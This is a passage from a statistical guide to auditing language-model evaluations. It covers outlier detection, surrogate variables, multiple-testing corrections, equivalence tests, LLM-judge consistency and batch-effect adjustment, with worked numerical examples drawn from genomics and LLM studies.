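It equals 768 if 768 components have equal variance. If two components hold at least 25% between them, the sum is at least 2 × 0.125², or 0.031, so the effective number is at most 32. This table compares 768 independent features with 30, for 40 runs in both cases:

| | 768 features | 30 features |
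|---|---|---|
| Largest sample eigenvalue from noise alone | 29 | 3.5 |
| Smallest true variance PCA can detect | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Average distance between runs | 39.2 | 7.7 |
| Increase in distance from a 3-unit shift in one feature | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The problems are milder with 30 features but don't disappear. The comparison is only a rough guide because Schaeffer and colleagues embedded single answers from 15 different models, and the averages of repeated runs of one model may vary in other directions. The 30 effective dimensions also come mainly from the directions with the most variance, so a fault in a direction with little variance may still have almost no effect on distances.

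### Shrinkage

One way to make the covariance matrix invertible is to mix it with a simpler matrix T:

S_shrunk = w × T + (1 − w) × S

T could have a variance of 1 for every feature and no correlations. With w = 0.5, a sample eigenvalue of 29 becomes 15 and one of 0 becomes 0.5, so the combined matrix can be inverted. Hubert and colleagues describe a version of MCD that does this, called the minimum regularized covariance determinant. It works even when there are fewer runs than features, and they report that it performed well in simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions.

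Shrinkage weakens the correlations that reveal unusual combinations. In the example with answer length and number of sentences, w = 0.5 halves the correlation from 0.9 to 0.45, and the odd run's squared distance falls from 45 to 8.2, just above the usual cut-off. In directions where the 40 runs show no variance, the result depends entirely on the assumed variance. The chi-squared cut-off also no longer applies after shrinkage, so the auditor has to set a threshold by simulation and check that it detects a deliberately planted fault.

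### Keeping a few components

The auditor can instead keep the first five or so components and calculate MCD distances from the runs' positions along them. The features need a common scale first, because otherwise answer length in words, with a variance in the thousands, will outweigh a refusal rate between 0 and 1.

This approach can miss a fault that lies outside the kept components. For example, if a bug adds a refusal to 1% of answers, it may move the average embedding much less than ordinary variation in style does. To catch such faults, the auditor can also measure the residual, the distance between each run and its reconstruction from the kept components. A fault confined to one feature can still be too small to notice in the residual, as the 0.11 figure shows.

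A plot of the first two components leaves out even more. In their 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues used such a plot to argue that many models' metaphors about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. Three clustering methods that didn't use the plot found at least four clusters for every topic. When a model labelled the metaphors by their text alone, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, with a long tail of other comparisons. An auditor who sees two groups of runs in a plot should check whether the groups also appear in more dimensions.

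### Robust components

Outliers can distort components as well as distances, because a single extreme run can shift the direction of the first component toward that run. ROBPCA, a robust version of PCA, combines MCD with a search over one-dimensional projections of the data. It still needs a small number of components, and it can miss the same low-variance faults as ordinary PCA.

Robust methods are also poorly suited to finding an even split. If 20 of the 40 runs used a different server, neither group is a minority, and a method that can set aside up to half the data may arbitrarily treat one group as outliers. Ordinary PCA may show the split clearly in its first component, so the auditor should run both ordinary and robust analyses. A run that is unusual only in the robust analysis was probably masked in the ordinary one.

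### Choosing features in advance

Choosing a few features before looking at the runs makes a test much more likely to detect faults that affect those features. For example, assume a fault shifts one feature by 3 standard deviations and the auditor knows the true average and covariance. With five independent features, the chi-squared test at the 97.5% cut-off flags the run about 50% of the time. With 768 independent features, it flags the run only 4% of the time, compared with 2.5% when there is no fault.

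The test misses faults that don't affect any of the listed features. Before the serving faults of August 2025, for example, few teams would have counted Thai characters in English answers. Averages can also dilute the effect of a fault that changes only a few answers in each run, so it helps to include some features that measure rare events, such as the share of answers much shorter than usual for that question.

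The auditor should choose features without using the results. If the auditor looks through 768 features and picks the five with the most extreme values, the chi-squared cut-off is meaningless, because a normal run would also look extreme on five features picked this way.

### Comparing one provider with the rest

Leshin and colleagues use an outlier score to compare companies that serve the same model. They measure the distance between each provider's embedded responses and the pooled responses of all the others from the same period, then divide it by the median distance across providers. A provider with a score of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the median provider. Calculating the score doesn't require a trusted reference or knowing which provider has a fault.

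Using the median limits how much one extreme provider can change the scale. But that provider's responses are also in the pool the others are compared with, which increases the others' distances and lowers its own score. With three or four providers, this could mask a moderate fault. Some provider will also always have the highest score, even if all of them serve the model perfectly, so the auditor needs to know how high the top score usually goes in that case.

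The score is designed to find one provider that differs from the others. If every provider installed the same faulty update on the same day, all the distances could stay the same. Leshin and colleagues suggest that an update that reaches providers at different times would instead appear as spikes in one provider after another.

### Looking for the cause in the logs

After finding unusual runs or a strong component, the auditor compares them with everything the team recorded: the date in the prompt, the day and hour of the run, the format, the software version, the server region, the judge and the batch settings. For a component, the auditor can plot the 40 runs' positions along it against each of these.

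Suppose five runs are outliers and all five used the same server region, which handled ten of the 40 runs. If the region were irrelevant, the probability that all five would come from those ten is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) = 0.0004

A match this close is strong evidence if the auditor suspected this region from the start. If the auditor checked 50 such groupings of runs, the probability that at least one would match this well by chance could be as high as 2%.

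With 40 runs, a correlation of 0.31 between a component and a logged quantity is significant at the 5% level. Comparing five components with six quantities takes 30 tests, so one or two can be expected to pass by chance. With a Bonferroni correction, the correlation has to reach about 0.48.

A match with a logged factor doesn't identify the cause if that factor is confounded with another, for example because the team moved to a new region in the same week that it updated its software. The logged factor may also be only a proxy for the real cause. In genomics, the processing date is often a proxy for unrecorded conditions such as laboratory temperature or ozone levels.

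The components may also match nothing in the logs. In DNA sequencing data from the 1000 Genomes Project, 32% of measurements were associated with the processing date, but up to 73% were associated with the second principal component. Some of that gap is expected because analysts calculate the components from the same measurements. But the gap may also mean that the date captured only part of the variation between batches.

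### Surrogate variables for unrecorded factors

Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) estimates unrecorded factors from the measurements themselves. Leek and Storey (2007) introduced it in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*. Their data form a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. In an audit, the rows could be the 1,000 questions and the columns the 40 runs, with the length of one answer in each cell. The model is

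value = row average + effect of the target factor + Σ(row's sensitivity × hidden factor) + noise

Suppose the target factor is which of two models the team ran. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. For each question, remove the average effect of the model and keep the residuals.
2. Find the principal components of the residuals. Shuffle each question's residuals among the runs independently, which destroys any pattern that the questions share, and recalculate the components. Repeat this many times and keep only the original components that explain significantly more variance than the shuffled ones.
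3. For each component kept, find the questions whose answers are associated with it.
4. Recalculate the components from the original values for those questions, and choose the one that best matches the component from step 2. This is the surrogate variable, a list with one number for each run.
5. Include the surrogate variable in later analyses as if it were a recorded factor.

Step 4 returns to the original values because a hidden factor is often correlated with the target factor, and a component of the residuals can't be. If model B ran mostly on one server, for example, the surrogate variable for server has to be able to correlate with model. If model B ran only on that server and model A only on another, SVA couldn't separate the effect of the server from the effect of the model.

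Leek and Storey tested surrogate variable analysis (SVA) on simulated studies with 1,000 genes and 20 samples, in which a hidden factor affected about 300 of the genes. SVA correctly found one surrogate variable in 99.5% of the studies, and the variable's average correlation with the hidden factor was 0.95. When the hidden factor had an average correlation of 0.50 with the target factor, SVA found one variable in 94.5% of the studies, and that variable's average correlation with the hidden factor was 0.94. SVA estimated the hidden factor well even though it identified only 30.5% of the affected genes in the first set of studies.

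They then applied SVA to kidney samples from 133 patients to find genes whose activity changes with age. The samples came from two types of kidney tissue, but they left tissue type out of the analysis. The top surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with tissue type. Without adjustment, 422 genes changed significantly with age. Adjusting for the true tissue type raised the number to 795, while adjusting for the surrogate variable instead raised it to 538 or 563 (the paper gives both figures). SVA therefore recovered tissue type quite well, but it produced less than half the increase in significant genes that came from using the true tissue type.

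These are favorable cases, because one strong factor affected a large share of the genes. The results also don't show how well SVA would work on language-model outputs, where the choice of rows matters a lot. The shuffling in step 2 assumes that rows are unrelated unless a hidden factor connects them. This is plausible for answers to different questions if the model handles each request separately, but not for the 768 numbers of an embedding, which are correlated because of how the embedding model works. With those numbers as rows, the test would probably find significant components even in 40 normal runs. The same problem occurs with questions as rows if several questions share a prompt, because their answers can affect each other.

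Genomics researchers generally use surrogate variable analysis (SVA) to remove unwanted variation, but *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* warns that SVA can also remove real but unknown biological differences. In Leek and Storey's own yeast experiment, several locations in the genome each affected hundreds or thousands of genes. SVA treated these effects as unwanted variation and removed most of them, as the researchers intended, although the effects were real biology. In an audit, a surrogate variable might similarly reflect a real change in the model under test. Removing it would make the runs agree better but hide the change the auditor was looking for.

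An auditor should therefore treat the surrogate variable as a clue. They can plot it over time and compare it with records outside the team's logs, such as a provider's incident reports. However, it may add little information beyond the first principal component. *Multicohort analysis unveils axon guidance pathways linking small for gestational age* reports that the surrogate variables in its analysis of umbilical cord blood were generally strongly correlated with the first component.

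### Correcting for many tests

Searching for an unknown cause can require many tests. Comparing 300 features with five logged factors takes 1,500 tests. If no feature depends on any factor, a 5% threshold still gives 1,500 × 0.05 = 75 false positives on average. Finding 80 significant results is therefore little evidence of a problem, although a report that listed only those 80 would look alarming.

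The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/1,500, or 0.00003, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. This is stricter than necessary if the auditor only wants a list of leads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

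kth smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/1,500

The auditor then reports the k smallest p-values. If k is 20, the threshold is 0.05 × 20/1,500 = 0.00067. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the reported results should be false.

Correlated features make the number of false positives far less predictable. The average is still 75, but one audit might have five and another 400, because a logged factor that matches one feature by chance also matches every similar feature. Leek and Storey show that when a hidden factor affects many genes, the p-values for genes with no real difference can look as if some came from real effects. They conclude that correcting the p-values afterward generally can't solve this, and that the analyst has to return to the original data.

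A permutation test can account for the correlations. The auditor shuffles the logged factors among the 40 runs, keeping each run's set of factors together, and repeats all 1,500 tests. Each run's features also stay together, so shuffling preserves the correlations between them. The auditor does this a few thousand times, records the smallest p-value each time, and counts how often chance produces one at least as small as the smallest in the real data.

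The runs also have to be exchangeable. They aren't if the service changed slowly over several months, and then anything the team changed halfway through will seem related to the outputs. Shuffling runs only within each week avoids this, but it can't test a factor that never varied within a week.

### Confirming a suspected cause

Even a corrected p-value from the 40 runs only justifies running a new test, because the same runs suggested the hypothesis. If the server region is the main suspected cause, the team should compare that region with another under controlled conditions, using a single measure chosen in advance, such as the share of unreadable answers. With only one test, an ordinary 5% threshold is enough.

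If the difference appears again, the region probably matters, although the team may still not know what is wrong there. If it doesn't appear, either the original match was a coincidence or someone has since fixed the fault. The saved outputs sometimes contain evidence of a fault that has been fixed. Replies that all stop at exactly 512 tokens, for example, suggest a length limit, and a different model name in the response logs is direct evidence of a substitution. Without such evidence, the team can report that the five runs were unusual but has to leave the cause open.

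## Judging a difference without a correct reference

Once an audit has confirmed that two templates give different scores, the team will want to know which score is right. The comparison can't settle this. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the format:

output = f(question) + g(format)

Say the model answers question 1 correctly 80% of the time with template 1 and 74% with template 2, and question 2 correctly 60% and 54% of the time. Here are three ways to split these numbers between f and g:

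| f(question 1) | f(question 2) | g(template 1) | g(template 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 0 | −6 |
| 74 | 54 | +6 | 0 |
| 77 | 57 | +3 | −3 |

Every row reproduces all four observations exactly, but template 2 lowers the model's accuracy in the first row, while template 1 raises it in the second. Adding any constant to every f and subtracting it from every g leaves the sums unchanged, so more questions, templates or reruns can't determine the constant.

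A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. The 6-point difference between the templates is identifiable, but the effect of template 1 alone is not. Statistical software handles this by setting one format's effect to zero or by making all the effects average zero. Both are conventions, and neither shows how the model behaves apart from any format.

### Harmless variants as the null hypothesis

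Testing whether two prompts give exactly the same distribution doesn't help to judge a difference, because a large enough sample will detect even a trivial one. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 (8B) whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. It answered "Yes" about 87.0% of the time, but about 94.8% of the time when they wrote "R.A. Fisher" with dots. They collected 168,700 answers for each version, though about 210 for each would have given an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% level. With 70,000 answers for each, a test would have the same chance of detecting a gap of half a percentage point.

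The dots may not explain the whole gap, because the paper gives two different wordings for the second prompt. In the main text both prompts end with "Was he great?", but in a figure caption the second ends with "Was he a great man?" The temperature may matter too. The main experiment used 1.9, which pulls probabilities toward 50%. If the first example also used 1.9 and only the two answers mattered, the gap at temperature 1 would be about 2 points instead of 8.

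Acharyya and colleagues propose a different null hypothesis, under which the new prompt behaves like one of a set of prompts that the user considers equivalent. This is a composite null hypothesis, because it allows many values instead of one. The test has four steps:

1. Draw m prompts at random from the set, collect r answers to each, and calculate each prompt's share of "Yes" answers, p₁ to pₘ.
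2. Collect r answers to the new prompt and calculate its share, p′.
3. Find the distance to the nearest variant, T = min |pⱼ − p′|.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if T is greater than a threshold ε.

If three harmless variants give 0.87, 0.90 and 0.95, a new prompt at 0.93 is 0.02 from the nearest of them, so T = 0.02. A new prompt at 0.70 has T = 0.17. With a threshold of 0.03, the test rejects only the prompt at 0.70.

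The number of variants affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose the true shares for harmless prompts are spread evenly between a and b. Without sampling noise, a harmless new prompt is farther than ε from all m variants with a probability of at most

(1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ

For a range of 0.40 to 0.60 and a threshold of 0.02, 22 variants keep this below 10%.

Adding variants also makes real differences harder to detect. The minimum distance can only fall as the list grows, because each new variant adds a noisy estimate that could land near p′ by chance. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces that noise, but the researchers' guarantee includes an error term of 2m/√r for m variants and r answers per prompt. With 20 variants, this term falls below 5% only when each prompt has more than 640,000 answers. The researchers say their bounds are often loose, so the test may work with far fewer answers.

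The main experiment varied Fisher's title, the spelling of his name, and the choice between "was a" and "worked as a" and between "statistician" and "biostatistician". It took about 100 hours on one GPU and cost about $200. The new test flagged the harmless change from "RA" to "R.A." much less often than the ordinary test did, but it could still detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". Detecting the smaller change to "geneticist" took a larger budget.

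The composite test works only for answers with two possible values, and the researchers have no version for full texts yet. When they compared full answers from a small Gemma model using energy distance, the test of exact equality again rejected the dotted version too often. The composite test's assumption of an even spread is also doubtful, since their own histogram of harmless prompts was uneven. If the harmless prompts cluster near 0.40 and 0.60, for example, the test may reject a new prompt at 0.50 even though it is within their range.

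The result also depends on which variants the user lists as harmless. Someone who listed "geneticist" could no longer detect that change. The auditor should therefore finalize the list before running the test. The list might contain layouts generated by a grammar for an audit of templates, or ordinary dates from the past year for an audit of dates.

### Testing whether an effect is small enough

The composite test assumes that a new prompt is harmless until the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes that conclusion more likely. Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the prompt makes a difference at least as large as a chosen margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends this approach because researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but this one can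 show that it is probably smaller than the margin.

The usual procedure for testing equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. For a margin of 2 points, one test has the null hypothesis that the true difference is +2 or more, and the other that it is −2 or less. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) explains, the auditor can claim equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses.

Suppose 1,000 questions run under both templates produce 33 gains and 30 losses with template 2. Accuracy rises by 0.3 points, and the standard error is about √63/1,000, or 0.79 points. The two test statistics are

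(0.3 − 2)/0.79 = −2.1

(0.3 + 2)/0.79 = 2.9

Both are beyond the one-sided 5% cut-off of 1.645, so the auditor can conclude that the templates' average accuracies differ by less than 2 points. Checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 is an equivalent test. The table compares this result with three others.

| Questions | Gains and losses | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
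|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 and 30 | 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.6 | no | yes |
| 300 | 10 and 9 | 0.3 | −2.1 to 2.7 | no | no |
| 1,000 | 43 and 23 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 250 and 150 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | yes | yes |

The second row is inconclusive because the test is too small to show either a difference or equivalence. In the last row, the effect is real but smaller than the team cares about.

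The auditor has to choose the margin in advance and base it on practical considerations. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) gives a medical example in which the margin is 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, because that is the change at which patients report feeling slightly better. For a leaderboard, a sensible margin might be half the typical gap between neighboring models. A team deciding whether to deploy a model could use the smallest difference that would change its decision.

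Individual answers can change even when the averages are equivalent, so the team can set a separate margin for churn. For example, the team could decide that changing the template should add no more than 2 percentage points to the churn between identical reruns.

### Substitutes for a reference

In practice, teams often choose something to stand in for the missing reference. Each choice rests on an assumption:

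| Substitute | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Human labels | People judge the items correctly and consistently |
| Single-item grading | An item's proper grade is the one it gets alone |
| Average over formats | The chosen formats are all acceptable and represent the rest |
| Open weights run locally | The local prompt, software and precision are the intended ones |
| Agreement among judges | The judges don't share the same errors |

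Of the five, only human labels provide evidence about correctness from outside the models. But they don't identify an undistorted format. If outputs from template 1 match the labels more often, that is a good reason to use it, but template 2 might do better on another task.

Grading each item alone removes the influence of neighboring items, but Xie and Alanwar describe it as "no privileged context". To compare it fairly with batched grading, they adjusted the threshold so that both gave the same number of positive decisions. The single-item decision differed from the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items, about as often as the decision from one batch differed from the majority of thirteen others (11.0%).

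Single-item decisions weren't consistently more accurate either. Xie and Alanwar looked at the items on which the single-item decision differed from the majority decision across fifteen batches. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batched majority agreed with the human label on more than half of those items, and in one of those four it agreed on 83%.

An average over formats depends on which formats the team includes. Messing requires all prompt variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. On MMLU, four such variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded it under the rule about answer format. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance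 attributed to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion seems right for measuring knowledge, but a team whose prompt lacks that instruction would need to know about the cut-off replies.

Averaging can also bring scores closer to human judgments. Messing tested this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. When judges rated answers on a five-point scale, averaging over five prompts and three judges raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5%. The gain was only 1.3 points when judges compared the two answers directly. Messing's test of confidence intervals on the same data is weaker evidence of correctness, because Messing used the average over all the prompts and judges as the true value. An interval could contain that average every time even if all the judges preferred the wrong answers.

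A local copy of an open model can reveal whether a hosted service behaves differently from the published weights, but it can't show which template or numerical precision is right, because running the local copy also requires choosing a template and precision.

### Why agreement doesn't show correctness

A panel of judges can agree more often and still be less accurate. Suppose three judges each make the right decision 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of items, and their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every item, but their majority is right only 80% of the time. Real judges probably fall between these cases, because many models are trained on similar text and may rate similar answers highly.

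Consistency within one judge has the same limit. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a statistical model from educational testing to separate the quality of an answer from the effects of the judge's prompt. The probability that an answer receives a score of k or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the answer's quality, which stays the same across prompt variants. Each variant has its own thresholds βₖ, which make it strict or lenient, and its own α, which determines how sharply scores respond to quality.

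This model has the same problem as f and g. Adding a constant to every θ and every β leaves θ − β unchanged, so scores alone can't distinguish good answers from a lenient judge. The researchers fix the scale by assuming that θ and the thresholds are normally distributed with mean 0, and that θ has variance 1. θ can therefore be used to rank answers, but not to tell whether they are good in an absolute sense.

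Choi and colleagues vary a judge's prompt with typos, line breaks and synonyms, then apply two criteria. First, the spread of θ within each score must be similar across variants, with a coefficient of variation below 0.1. Second, more than 70% of the variance in the estimates of θ must come from differences between answers rather than estimation error. Only judges that meet both criteria are then compared with human ratings.

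It makes sense to check a judge's consistency before comparing it with people, because an inconsistent judge can't agree with them reliably. The researchers call θ "genuine quality", but it measures whatever the judge responds to consistently. A judge that scores longer answers higher under every wording could pass both criteria, and only the comparison with human ratings would reveal the bias.

### Responding to a confirmed effect

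If an effect is larger than the team's margin, the team can remove the factor, hold it constant, average over it, report the range or adjust for it statistically.

Removing the factor works for a date line that the team controls, for neighboring items in a prompt, and for compute batches on a server with batch-invariant kernels. It can't work for layout, since every prompt has one. It also makes sense only if the factor is absent when people use the model. If a product's prompt always includes the date, a score measured without the date comes from a prompt the product never uses.

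Pinning a date makes the result repeatable, but the result still depends on which date was chosen. Suppose accuracy varies between dates with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A team that pins 26 June may get the same score on every rerun, but that score could be 2 points above the average over all dates, and the reruns would not reveal the difference.

Pinning also lets a team choose a value that raises its score. Messing gives the expected gain from reporting the best of K configurations as the standard deviation times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For ten dates and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gain is about 1.54 × 1.5, or 2.3 points. The team should therefore choose the date before it sees any scores.

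Averaging suits factors whose levels are interchangeable, such as dates or equivalent layouts. Messing recommends reporting how much the result changes with each deliberate choice, such as the temperature or the scoring method, unless the team averages over several designs. A range is also better than an average when the worst case matters, as in a safety test.

### Statistical adjustment and its failures

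Statistical adjustment needs no new runs, and genomics researchers have long used it. The simplest method subtracts each batch's average from every value in that batch, but this can remove real differences when the groups being compared are unevenly divided across batches.

Suppose model B truly scores 5 points higher than model A, 75 to 70, and the batches have no effect. Batch 1 contains 90 answers from A and 10 from B, and batch 2 contains 10 from A and 90 from B. The batch averages are 70.5 and 74.5. After subtraction, the averages are

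model A: (90 × (−0.5) + 10 × (−4.5))/100 = −0.9

model B: (10 × 4.5 + 90 × 0.5)/100 = +0.9

The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 1.8. Most of the difference between the batches came from the models, and the correction removed it along with any batch effect.

A more careful method estimates the model and batch effects together and subtracts only the batch effects. The estimated gap is then correct on average, but Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show that later tests on the adjusted data can be far too confident. The information about the gap comes from comparisons within batches, and the effective sample size of a batch is

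ν = 1/(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of answers from each model. In the example, each batch contributes 1/(1/90 + 1/10) = 9, for a total of 18. An analyst who treats the adjusted data as free of batch effects would calculate 1/(1/100 + 1/100) = 50. The reported standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √(50/18), or 1.67. If the models were actually equal, a test at the 5% level would find a difference about 24% of the time.

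More data don't solve this problem if the proportions stay the same. It persisted when Nygaard and colleagues simulated studies with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces it to correlation among the adjusted values. Each value depends on an estimated batch effect, so an error in that estimate shifts all the values in the batch together. Later tests that treat the values as independent don't account for this correlation.

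Much of the concern is about ComBat, a popular correction method that stabilizes its estimates by combining information across genes. Nygaard and colleagues reanalyzed a study comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. They found 2,011 significant genes when they corrected the data with ComBat while preserving the differences between treatments, and 11 when they instead included batch in the statistical model for comparing the drugs.

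Those two numbers may overstate the effect of the correction alone. In *Letter to the Editor response* (Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind, 2016), the original study's researchers note that the alternative analysis also averaged repeated measurements of the same sample. Nygaard and colleagues agree that counting such repeats as separate observations strongly affects the results. But they also avoided this dispute by testing the method on random numbers arranged in the study's layout, and they warn that the method fails this kind of check in unbalanced designs.

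Their second example is less clear. In a study of 30 samples, the number of significant results fell from 1,003 with ComBat to 377 with the batch in the model. But the groups were only slightly uneven across batches, with a total effective sample size of 6.8, compared with 7.2 when the batches are ignored. By their own formula, the standard error would be only about 3% too small, so something else probably contributed. One possible cause is that ComBat also adjusts the variance of each batch, which Li and colleagues found can make results look either too strong or too weak.

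ComBat can still work well. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (2011) compared six methods for correcting batch effects and found that ComBat performed best overall. Batch effects accounted for nearly half of the variation in that paper's brain data, so leaving them uncorrected would also have been a serious mistake.

The safest approach for an evaluation team is to run both models in equal proportions in every batch, then include batch as a term in the statistical model that estimates the gap between them. If only adjusted data are available, Li and colleagues' method estimates the correlations that the adjustment introduced and accounts for them in the later test. Neither approach works if each batch contains only one model, because the effective sample size is then zero.

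An auditor can also test the analysis by replacing the scores with random draws, keeping the real assignment of models to batches, and running the whole analysis many times. If much more than 5% of the runs show a significant difference, the analysis is faulty.

### What to report

Nygaard and colleagues found that most papers using ComBat described the correction in a sentence or two and often omitted the settings, so readers couldn't tell whether the results were affected. A report on an evaluation should give enough detail to avoid this:

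- the full rendered prompt, including any date, or how much of it the provider hides
- the model version, server software, numerical precision, decoding settings and compute batch size, as far as the team knows them
- the extraction rule and, if there is a judge, its model, prompt and prompt batch size
- the levels of each factor tested, how the team chose them, and how many runs each combination received
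- the change in score with its interval, the churn or flip rate, and the same figures for identical reruns
- the margin or list of harmless variants, and when the team fixed it
- the response to any effect, with results before and after a statistical adjustment.

For graded batches, Xie and Alanwar also recommend reporting how many decisions differ between batch and single-item grading, between two random partitions, and after a trivial change such as renaming the items.

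The main result can still fit in a few lines. For the third row of the equivalence test table, a team could write: "Template 2 scored 2.0 points higher than template 1 on 1,000 questions (90% interval 0.7 to 3.3). Changing the template altered 66 marks, compared with 20 between identical reruns. We set a 2-point margin before the run and could not show equivalence, so we report both scores."
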